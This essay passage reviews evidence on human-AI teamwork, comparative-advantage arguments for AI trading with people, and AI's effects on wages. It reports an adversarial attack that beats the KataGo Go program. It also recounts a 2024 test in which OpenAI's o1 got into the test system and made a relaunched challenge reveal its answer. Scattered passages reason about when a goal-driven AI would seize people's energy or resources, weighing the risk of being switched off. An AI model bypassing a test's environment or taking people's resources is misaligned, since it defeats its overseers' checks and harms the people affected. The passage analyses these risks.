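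The gain can be large, though, when the human and the AI rely on different clues. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's assessment is unknown, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. A hospital that treated only patients who were more likely ill than not would therefore treat a patient flagged by both, but not one flagged by either alone.

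### Making decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of the earlier experiments. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it expresses differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of their two members by 0.23. On average, using the stronger member alone would have given better results.

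The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

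One research team they cite tested people on two different tasks, using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. If the errors on the reviews were independent, people and the AI disagreed about nearly half of them, and people working with the AI had to choose correctly in 69 per cent of those disagreements to match its score, but did so in only about 60 per cent.

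This split gives reason to doubt that team gains will last, because as AI improves, more tasks will be like the hotel task, where AI is the stronger member, and fewer like the bird task. Some people hoped generative AI would change the pattern, because a person can discuss a problem with a chatbot, whereas an older classifier gives only a label and perhaps a percentage. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code the newer experiments, which yielded 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better member alone, by 0.35. People also gained most from working with AI on tasks where the AI was already better than they were.

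The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap widely and the new figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The new figure also rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI checked a sample of 30 papers and agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which to include, and the human checks were small. Still, both figures are negative, and they come from almost entirely separate sets of experiments.

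Dividing the work may be more promising than sharing each decision. If the person does one part of a task and the AI another, nobody has to judge who is right. In the earlier set, only three experiments had fixed in advance who would do what, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance. In the newer set, teams with some division of labour did better relative to their stronger member, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors and treat this result as something to explore in future experiments. The task must also divide into parts that can be handled separately. When Xu and colleagues gave people only the parts of a question that the AI was unsure about, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve on detecting deception, where the evidence tends to come from the conversation as a whole.

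Individual experiments still give mixed results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock saw a language model's proposal, itself based on a standard ordering formula, before making each decision. They outperformed both people with only the formula and the model with the formula, beating the better of the two by 10.2 per cent. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), however, combining the best human forecaster of business ventures with the best language model did not improve on the model alone. That test merged forecasts people had already finished, so it cannot rule out a gain from working together.

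### Diagnosing patients

Early results for mixed teams in medicine were discouraging, even though the field should suit them because mistakes are serious and doctors have long training. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

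*From Tool to Teammate* then tested a different way for the two to work together. Doctor and AI each made their own diagnosis, and the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82, compared with 75 for clinicians using traditional resources. This is an improvement on the earlier trial, and it suggests that the doctors there had mostly lacked a good way of using the model. But the AI alone scored 90 per cent. Its lead over the teams was not statistically significant, so the trial gives no evidence that the teams did better than the AI alone and does not clearly show that they did worse.

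The best medical evidence for mixed groups comes from Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined separate diagnoses from doctors and language models by a fixed rule and found that groups containing both were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Unlike a doctor consulting a chatbot, these doctors made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, so the models' mistakes could not influence them and no individual had to decide when to overrule a model. Collecting people's judgements before showing them the AI's answers probably helps preserve the value of those judgements.

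All three studies used written cases, so they may well underestimate doctors. Somebody has already examined the patient, noticed what matters and typed it up, so the doctor and the AI start from the same facts. In Amin's model, their overlap would be about as high as it can be. At a bedside, the doctor may notice that the patient is out of breath or seems frightened of her husband, and an AI working from the notes gets this information only if the doctor writes it down. These trials did not measure that advantage, which cameras and microphones would reduce.

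### Writing and designing

In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams that created something, such as a text or an image, outperformed their stronger member by 0.19. With only 34 measurements, the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.48, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was too large to attribute to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves different kinds of labour, which humans and AI can naturally divide. For example, a person can come up with the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the bricks and leaves. In most of the decision experiments, both sides did the whole job.

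Teams may gain on creative tasks simply because AI has not yet pulled ahead of people there. In the newer experiments, people and AI performed about equally well alone on creative tasks, while AI was clearly ahead on decisions. If AI pulls ahead on creative tasks too, the gain could shrink as the others have. Vaccaro and colleagues do not give a figure for the team gain on creative tasks in their 2026 paper, so it is hard to say whether it is already shrinking.

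Success is also harder to define in creative writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that story ideas from AI made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike. Each writer has a reason to use the AI, but readers end up with less variety. Scoring stories one at a time doesn't measure that loss, or what a person might contribute by writing something no model would have suggested.

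### Chess and Go

People who expect a long partnership with AI often point to chess. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. Kasparov's advantage was that he calculated better than Topalov, and the computers removed most of it.

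In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers at once. According to Kasparov, they won because they were skilled at getting their programs to look deeply into the right positions. They did this better than grandmasters who were more inclined to trust their own chess judgment. Their win is an exception to the pattern in the meta-analyses, since the programs were far better at chess than the two men.

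Human-computer teams still won freestyle events as late as 2014. Since then chess programs have become much stronger, particularly after they adopted neural networks to judge positions, and they need far less human guidance about which moves to examine. Such teams now compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow computers. Nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws, because a strong program almost never loses, with or without a person's help. Careful players may still occasionally find a plan that a computer undervalues, so the human contribution may not be zero, but it is certainly far smaller than in 2005.

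The partnership lasted at least 17 years after programs surpassed humans, longer than the 15 years Licklider's study group had allowed for. But it ended because the programs became able to do the managing too.

The history of Go is more favourable to people. Programs overtook the best human players in 2016, and KataGo, a free program, later became stronger still. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a new program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of the games between them. The new program was not good at Go in general, but it got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the method and then, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player.

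A human player can easily see that such a ring is in trouble. KataGo is superhuman, yet it makes errors that a much weaker partner would not, so KataGo with an amateur watching for rings would be safer than KataGo alone. But people had played KataGo for years without finding the flaw, and it took a computer search to expose it. In ordinary games the human watcher would have almost nothing to do. The watcher is valuable against an opponent who is looking for the AI's mistakes, which is a more common situation in fraud and warfare than in most work.

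The flaw has also been hard to fix. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped the old attack. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defence, the attackers won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of the time, mostly with variations on the ring. Even so, a simple program that counts the free points around each ring might replace human watchers and avoid their lapses in attention.

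### Reasons that have nothing to do with ability

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that people could still have a part in the work after AI loses the weaknesses that team gains may depend on. They accept that people can contribute abilities that AI lacks, such as tasting a recipe that an AI has designed from its chemistry, but they doubt that these differences will keep people involved forever. AI may copy the useful part of a human ability or get the same result in another way. They offer two further reasons for people to stay involved, which could hold however much AI improves.

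One reason to keep people involved is that they may value taking part. A student works through a proof to understand it, and would gain little from someone else's perfect proof. A doctor who is responsible for a treatment has to be able to review it and refuse it. These are good reasons for people to stay involved, but they don't give an AI with its own goals a reason to want them there. The exception is when the law requires the doctor's approval. The AI then needs a signature, however little the doctor's judgement improves the treatment.

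The other reason, which Fourati and colleagues consider the strongest, is that people often do not know what they want until they see some possibilities. Somebody asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that they want a warm neighbourhood café. Their goal took shape as they compared the pictures, and a different set might have led to a different goal. If so, an AI cannot do the whole job alone, because part of the job is the person working out what they want.

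An AI that was clever enough might predict what the person would end up choosing and produce the café immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that the person might reject it, because they never made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the AI also persuaded them with an explanation, the explanation would replace the comparisons, and the person would still take part, but more briefly. I find this convincing as an account of what it takes for somebody to choose a picture for themselves. I find it less convincing as a limit on automation, since being persuaded by a single message is a very small role for the person. Such persuasion also comes close to manipulation, a danger that Fourati and colleagues discuss.

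The argument covers only goals that come from people, so its relevance to an AI depends on whose goals the AI is pursuing. An AI has to involve people if it is trying to give them what they want or needs them to be satisfied customers. An AI designing a data center for its own use may also change its mind as it looks at drafts, but it can do so alone or with other AI systems. It has a reason to show the drafts to a person only if the person might spot something it has missed.

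## Does comparative advantage give AI a reason to trade with people?

An AI that did every job better than any person might still gain by leaving some jobs to people. If Ana is faster than Ben at both cooking and cleaning, but her advantage is greater in cooking, both can save time when she cooks and he cleans. David Ricardo made the same point about countries in 1817, using the example of English cloth and Portuguese wine. His theory of comparative advantage appeals to people who are hopeful about AI because it doesn't require humans to remain better than AI at anything.

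### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example based on energy use. A person needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and 10,000 to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is 2,000 times as efficient at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos.

Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. Both gain, because the person gets two hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video using 10 joules instead of 20.

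This works because the person and the AI give up different numbers of hamburgers to make a video. The person gives up one and the AI gives up four, so any price between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off. If the AI needed 5 joules for either good, it would also give up one hamburger per video, and no price would benefit both. Such an exact match would be a coincidence, so some trade nearly always benefits both. The arithmetic does not determine the price, though. At 1.01 hamburgers per video, almost the whole gain goes to the AI. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also notes that the theory shows that two parties gain from trade but not how they share the gain.

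The LessWrong post then adds an option that the theory leaves out: the AI could take the person's energy. The swap saves the AI 10 joules, but taking the energy that the person spends on one video would give it 10,000 joules, a thousand times as much. The AI could make 500 videos with that energy.

Progress in AI makes this worse. If the AI needed only a tenth as much energy for everything, the swap would save it one joule, while it could make 5,000 videos with the person's 10,000 joules. The AI can never save more energy by buying a video than it would have used to make one, so it saves less on each purchase as it becomes more efficient.

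The post also claims that if the person can make 100 videos a day and the universe lasts for one day, the AI would try to take the person's energy even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. The person's million joules would make 50,000 videos, so this is right if the AI would lose about one video by failing. But a failed attempt would probably end the trade too. The trade saves the AI 1,000 joules over 100 videos, so the AI would need better than one chance in 1,000 of getting the million joules. It would need much better odds if people could switch it off afterwards.

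The post accepts that an AI will trade with people if they already have some protection against theft. But in that case the protection keeps them safe, and comparative advantage only explains why they and the AI then trade.

### What the theory takes for granted

Ricardo's theory compares trading with living apart. It assumes that each party keeps its own resources, and that the stronger party has limited labour and cannot easily copy itself. It also assumes that dealing with the other party takes little effort, and that the weaker party will survive whatever happens.

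In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the pseudonymous writer Sherrinford drops the assumption about resources by imagining a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders everybody there to make wine. The dictator should still give each country the work in which it has a comparative advantage. But the Portuguese can no longer refuse the deal and live on what they make for themselves, so whether they benefit depends on the dictator.

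Countries that could take what they want by force often trade anyway. One reason, which the LessWrong post points out, is that much of a country's value is in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which an invader would have to rebuild. But energy is just as useful to someone who steals it as to its owner, and the same is true of much of what an AI might want from people, such as land for data centers.

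The assumption about copying probably fits AI worst. Ana leaves the cleaning to Ben because she cannot cook and clean at the same time. If she could cheaply make a copy of herself for the evening, she would stop hiring Ben as soon as he charged more than the copy cost.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made a web tool that divides work between 10 people and 10 AIs. In the tool, the people still have useful work even when the AIs are much better at everything. Simon Lermen objects in *Comparative advantage and AI* that the number of AIs isn't fixed. With more chips, a company can run more copies, so one copy can make hamburgers while another makes videos.

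The best reply to Lermen is that chips and electricity also cost something. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the cases that need a lot of context. An AI could take those too, but it could have used the same computing power to diagnose thousands of other scans. As long as computing is scarce, an AI gives something up whenever it does a job that a person could have done.

Dealing with people could use up the gain from trade even if the AI's time were scarce. In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules per swap, about as much as a phone uses in a few seconds. But it has to describe the video it wants, wait for the person to make it, and check that it contains a cat. If this takes more than 10 joules, the AI does better to make the video itself. The numbers are invented, but any AI that becomes more efficient will save less on each trade, so dealing with people has to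 take less energy too. The AI can get faster at writing instructions and checking results, but it can't do much about how long a person takes.

The remaining assumption is that the weaker party will go on existing. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day. The person in the example makes 100 videos a day, which the AI could make for 2,000 joules, so it would never give more than that for the day's work. Keeping the worker alive takes over 4,000 times as much. Both sides gain from the trade if the person already has food, but the person cannot live on what the trade provides. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is optimistic about wages, but its author agreed with a reader who objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work without guaranteeing them enough to eat. Its optimism relies on the further claim that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes.

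Lermen concludes that comparative advantage doesn't meaningfully apply to advanced AI. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, thinks it nearly always applies in theory, but that this hardly matters. We can use it to work out who should do which task to maximize total output, but not what anyone will earn, so human pay could still fall towards zero.

Dillon is right about the arithmetic except, as Lermen mentions, when people cannot make anything that the AI can use, because then there is nothing to trade. Krier's tool assigned people to crafts, furniture and therapy for other people, and it is hard to see what use an AI with its own goals would have for a handmade chair. Dillon also complains that Lermen attacked a view that nobody held, since Krier had said that comparative advantage would not be enough for people to flourish. Lermen answers that he has seen people claim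 that it would be enough.

### Would an AI sell us sunlight?

The best-known argument against the hope that AI will trade with people comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) replies to people who think that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. Such an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would lose that share of the Sun's energy if it left a gap for Earth.

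That share is tiny, but Yudkowsky denies that its size makes the AI likely to give it up. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks.

To buy Earth's sunlight instead, people would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. He compares the plan with selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued a cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much, because he can get one for less elsewhere.

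He accepts Ricardo's theory and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. By trading, the less productive country cuts its work from 50 hours to 45. But the calculation counts only hours of labour and leaves out the land the workers live on and the food they eat, which somebody else might want.

The argument also requires that the AI has a use for all the energy it can get. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that took a few gigawatts and stopped would fail commercially, and that its makers would replace it with a more driven one. As an early sign of such drive, he describes a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. When one of the hacking challenges failed to start, o1 got into the system running the test, launched a new copy of the challenge and made it print the answer. He adds that a chess program that plays superbly but lets its opponent have a pawn or two would be more complicated to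 build than one that fights for every pawn.

One reader answered with two programs that do relax. HexHex, trained to maximise its chance of winning the board game Hex, can play casually once it is sure to win. KataGo, the Go program, would sometimes pass when it calculated that another move would not change its chances, and an early attack exploited this. But a player of either game can't do better than win, while an AI trying to make as many videos as possible would have no such limit. The examples show that how much energy an AI would try to get depends on its goal. This is a reason to doubt that every superintelligent AI would try to take all the sunlight, though one that did would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

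Other readers questioned the comparison with Arnault. By one reader's estimate, he has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for people in need would have been right. Yudkowsky's answer is that Arnault gives to causes he wants to support, and that this desire matters far more than his wealth. A further reply was that people are already here and an AI has to do something about them, so humanity is not just one of countless causes it might pick. Another reader disagreed, imagining a superintelligent AI explaining that many earlier AI models have just as good a claim and would each like an Earth too.

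Sparing Earth might also take more resources than Yudkowsky estimated. The collectors would give off heat as infrared radiation, and one reader pointed out that Earth would receive this on top of its usual sunlight. The AI would then have to leave a gap for sunlight and also either build a shield or direct the heat elsewhere.

The most serious complaint is that the essay answers a weak version of the hope. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligent AIs might care about people a little. That could be enough for them to save Earth, because doing so would take only a small share of their resources. Yudkowsky does not try to refute this in the essay. He says he is attacking only the claim that the size of the solar system would keep people safe under an AI that doesn't care about them. That limit is fair, and Christiano's argument doesn't support the hope of trade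 anyway. An AI that spares people because it cares about them is slightly aligned, and it would not need to buy anything from them.

Other critics defend trade directly. Billionaires pay ordinary workers far more than $77 because the workers' labour is worth more to them than a cookie. One critic objects that Yudkowsky never shows that people will have nothing comparable to offer AI. The critic adds that taking Earth's sunlight would have drawbacks for an AI, including human resistance and the distrust of other AIs. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that sufficiently advanced technology would almost eliminate these drawbacks.

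They would have to be very close to zero, because the tiny share also weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If Earth's sunlight is worth only 4.5 ten-billionths of the AI's income, a one in 2 billion risk of losing everything would make taking it a bad bet. The odds in the hamburger example were so different because the person's energy was worth a lot to the AI. The essay therefore shows that comparative advantage does not guarantee that an AI would leave people any sunlight, but it does not show that an AI would take it. That depends on what people can make and on what the AI would give up or risk by taking their resources, and Yudkowsky estimates neither.

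### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI will trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. They think this is because ants are too weak to have anything we need, and because we could take it if they did. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this explanation is wrong.

Ants could do a lot for us. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, look for leaks inside walls, and drive other insects off crops, which farmers have used them to do since about AD 400. They could also leave our kitchens. We can't get most of this by force, since attacking an ant colony gains us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

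Grace also estimates what the ants would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, so perhaps $5 a day would tempt them away from foraging. She bases her estimate of their work on the meat ant, a species that strips animal carcasses. If a colony clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams of crumbs she guesses fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and a meat ant colony may not have a million members, but the ants could be several times worse than she thinks and still be cheap. Sweeping floors is also one of the jobs at which they have the least advantage over us.

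In Grace's view, we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them which job we want done or that we would give them something in return, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Humans and AI do not have this problem. An AI might have many ideas that no person could follow, but a useful deal can be simple. Both we and the ants would gain if they could understand just that we would leave honey in the garden once they left the house.

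Some animal behavior supports her view. Macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' belongings and hand them back for snacks. The macaques have no language and are far less intelligent than the tourists, but each side can show the other what it wants.

Lermen is not convinced by the argument, because he thinks ants with a language would still be too limited to be useful. An ant sent to spy on China could not understand what a submarine was. People might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligent AI wanted. This is a good reason to expect that people could not do some kinds of work for AI, but it doesn't rule out simple errands. Someone who collects a parcel for an AI agent through RentAHuman doesn't need to know what is in it or why the agent wants it.

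A lack of communication is a weaker explanation for how people treat animals that do understand us. People can give a dog instructions and reward it for following them, but they also decide what it eats, when it breeds and often when it dies. Beekeepers look after their bees, though mainly to the extent that healthy bees are useful to them. These animals are more useful to people than ants are, and people have responded by owning and breeding them. Grace's supporters could reply that a dog understands commands but not contracts, so it can't bargain over its terms as a person could. But enslaved people could talk and bargain as well as their owners, so even if communication is necessary for trade, it does not stop the stronger party from choosing ownership instead.

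In a discussion of Lermen's post, one reader offers mosquitoes as a better example than ants. We could give them stored blood from cattle or pigs if they agreed never to bite us again, which would probably be cheaper and less harmful to the environment than wiping them out. The reader says we don't do this because mosquitoes can't make agreements, not because we are more powerful. Another reader objects that we would be giving mosquitoes blood to stop them hurting us, which differs from the trades people hope to make with AI. People could offer an AI the same deal only if they could harm it. The objector adds that people take up land and energy that an AI could use for more chips, so it would also have to consider what it gives up by leaving them where they are.

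Grace accepts that the comparison with ants may overstate how useful people will be to AI. Ants can do things that no human or human-made machine can do, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She wonders whether AI will want to trade with ants for longer than with people. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, and points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way.

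How long these uses last depends on the alternatives. Lermen notes that we cannot build reliable robots as small as ants, but a superintelligent AI could probably build better workers than us. In Grace's cafeteria, the ants are worth $5 a day because the only alternative is a person who charges $35 an hour. If a robot could sweep the floor for $4 a day, the owner would have no reason to hire the ants, no matter how well they could communicate.

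## If AI could do every job, would human work keep its value?

An AI that could do every job would limit human wages, just as the robot limits what the cafeteria will pay the ants. Economists disagree about how high that limit would be and whether a person could live on it.

Most of them are asking whether the people who own AI will employ other people. They treat AI as property and assume that its owners want to make money. Whether an AI with goals of its own would need people is a separate question, and the same facts can lead to different answers to the two questions. A restaurant owner may keep human waiters because diners like them, but an AI that wanted the building for a data center would have no use for the waiters or the diners.

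### Noah Smith's doctor

Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that it will always need computing power, which people don't. Suppose a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when an AI uses it to see a patient for an hour, and $2,000 when the AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the hour. If the AI saw the patient, its owner would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so it pays to leave the patient to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

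The example explains why the doctor still has a job, but she cannot earn more than the $200 her hour produces. Smith expects good pay because he thinks AI would make society enormously rich. In his view, if average income reached $10 million a year, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Some readers objected, much as Lermen did, that with enough cheap computing AI could do both jobs. Smith answered that no amount of computing would be enough, because a richer society finds more uses for AI, which keeps raising the value of its best alternative use. This is the weakest step in his argument. Owners give computing to the most valuable jobs first, so additional chips go to less valuable ones. Once AI has done all the engineering worth $2,000 an hour, the next chip may well go to medicine. The doctor keeps her job only if valuable new uses appear as fast as new chips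 do. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues more broadly that his model relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world so unlike ours.

For now, computing power for the best models is fairly scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once, far fewer than the number of human workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models.

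Smith makes an exception for energy. Scarcity protects human jobs only if people do not need the scarce thing themselves. If owners could create unlimited computing power by using more energy, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. His example is the Colorado River, where farm businesses take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

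He doubts that energy will be the main limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making computing expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, his repost of the essay two years later, presents the essay as an argument for restricting the land and energy that data centers can use. Good wages may then depend on a law as well as on economics.

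### The price of replacing a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens if AI can do every kind of work and the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, defines bottleneck work as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy and delivering goods. All other work is supplementary. For example, an economy could grow forever with a fixed number of live concerts without ticket prices rising out of control.

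AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. Suppose it grew food but left all deliveries to people. Computing would increase while the number of people stayed the same, so food would pile up in warehouses. The owners of the computing could produce more by moving some of it into delivery. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods, and its own costs then set their relative price.

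People and computing now do the same work, so their contributions add up:

output = *A* × (computing + human work measured in computing)

Here *A* is the value of what one more unit of computing produces. Supplementary jobs that AI leaves to people add a further, limited amount.

People matter much less to output when their work is added to that of machines than when the two are multiplied. Suppose we find output by multiplying the number of people by the number of machines and taking the square root. With 100 people and 10,000 machines, output is 1,000, and if half the people leave, it falls to 707. But if each person does the work of one machine, output is 10,100, and losing half the people reduces it to 10,050. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to this, because in his AI economy half of us could stop working and not be missed, whereas today the economy would collapse.

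A worker's wage settles at *A* times the amount of computing that could replace them. Employers would not pay more, because computing could do the job for less. Competition among employers would keep the wage from falling much lower, because each hour of human work frees some computing for another use. People in supplementary jobs that AI does not do earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise AI would take over those jobs too.

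Smith is therefore right that human work does not become worthless, but in this model *A* settles at a fixed value instead of continuing to rise as chips multiply. Wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research, which makes each unit of computing more productive. By the same formula, this would raise wages, though labour's share would still fall towards zero.

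Whether people can live on such a wage depends on prices. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 hours on a chip, at $5 an hour, to do a bookkeeper's monthly work, and the bookkeeper needs $1,500 a month to live.

| | Chip-hours needed | Price of a chip-hour | Highest monthly wage | Monthly cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Software becomes ten times as efficient | 100 | $5 | $500 | $1,500 |
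| Demand for computing then raises its price tenfold | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Energy shortages raise the price of computing and food instead | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $6,000 |

The third row shows the outcome Smith hopes for, and the last shows his exception. Restrepo assumes that software eventually stops improving, so the number of chip-hours levels off, but in his model the resulting wage could still be too low to live on.

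AI is getting cheaper very quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of benchmark fell five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI has since estimated a 13-fold fall each year. Even at a fivefold fall each year, the bookkeeper's maximum wage would drop from $5,000 to $1,500 in about nine months. The price of AI bookkeeping may not follow the benchmarks, though, and no price can fall this fast forever.

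Econlib suggests that the price of computing may soon stop falling, because today's transistors are only about 140 times as wide as the smallest that physics allows. But shrinking transistors 140-fold in both length and width would fit almost 20,000 times as many into the same area. Better software can lower the price further without any change to the chips.

Restrepo also argues that AI would leave workers as a group no poorer. If 1 per cent of them moved to a region without AI and worked as people do today, they would produce as much as they do today. In an efficient AI economy, moving them could not raise total output, so they must have been producing at least that much before they moved. In a competitive market their combined wages match what they produce, so total wages are no lower than before AI.

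The argument does not apply to individual workers. If software is the main limit on AI, a group's pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do, whereas the change is gradual if computing is the main limit. The region without AI would also have to compete with the AI economy for land, minerals and energy. Restrepo expects this competition to do limited damage, because AI would help increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that people also own such resources and would earn more from them.

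Some of this could apply to an AI with its own goals. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that people would trade with ants. Even a superintelligent AI would have other uses for its computing power, so it might pay a person whose work saved some of it. But it would pay only for work that served its goals, and Restrepo's wage formula assumes that the AI cannot take what it wants without paying.

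### If some tasks stay out of reach

Restrepo assumes that AI can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also consider what happens if it can't. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do more of them. A finished product requires all the tasks, so doing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage in another.

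At first, automation raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where they are scarce. But as people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, the scarcity disappears. In this model it has gone once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

capital / (capital + labour),

with both measured by how much work they can do. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at 10/11, or 91 per cent.

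Wages can fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with ten times as much capital, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do just over 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. Workers then earn roughly what they did without any automation, though the economy is eleven times as large.

Wages so far fit the rising part of this curve. According to Noahpinion, the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. But wages would have risen over that period even if they were going to collapse later, so past growth is poor evidence about what happens when machines can do nearly everything.

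In the long run, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but automation leaves fewer of them. If human abilities have a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, wages can rise forever, provided that automation is slow enough. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for saving and productivity, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 per cent a year, and collapse when it shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year.

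Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages would change as AI advances. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long series of hard ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again, though that may be too late to help people who lost their jobs early on.

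These results assume that people can keep building machines without running out of any resource. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, investment slows and automation outpaces it, even if there are always some tasks that only people can do. In their simulation, where owners of the resource receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years. By year 25, workers are no longer scarcer than capital.

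### Below the cost of living

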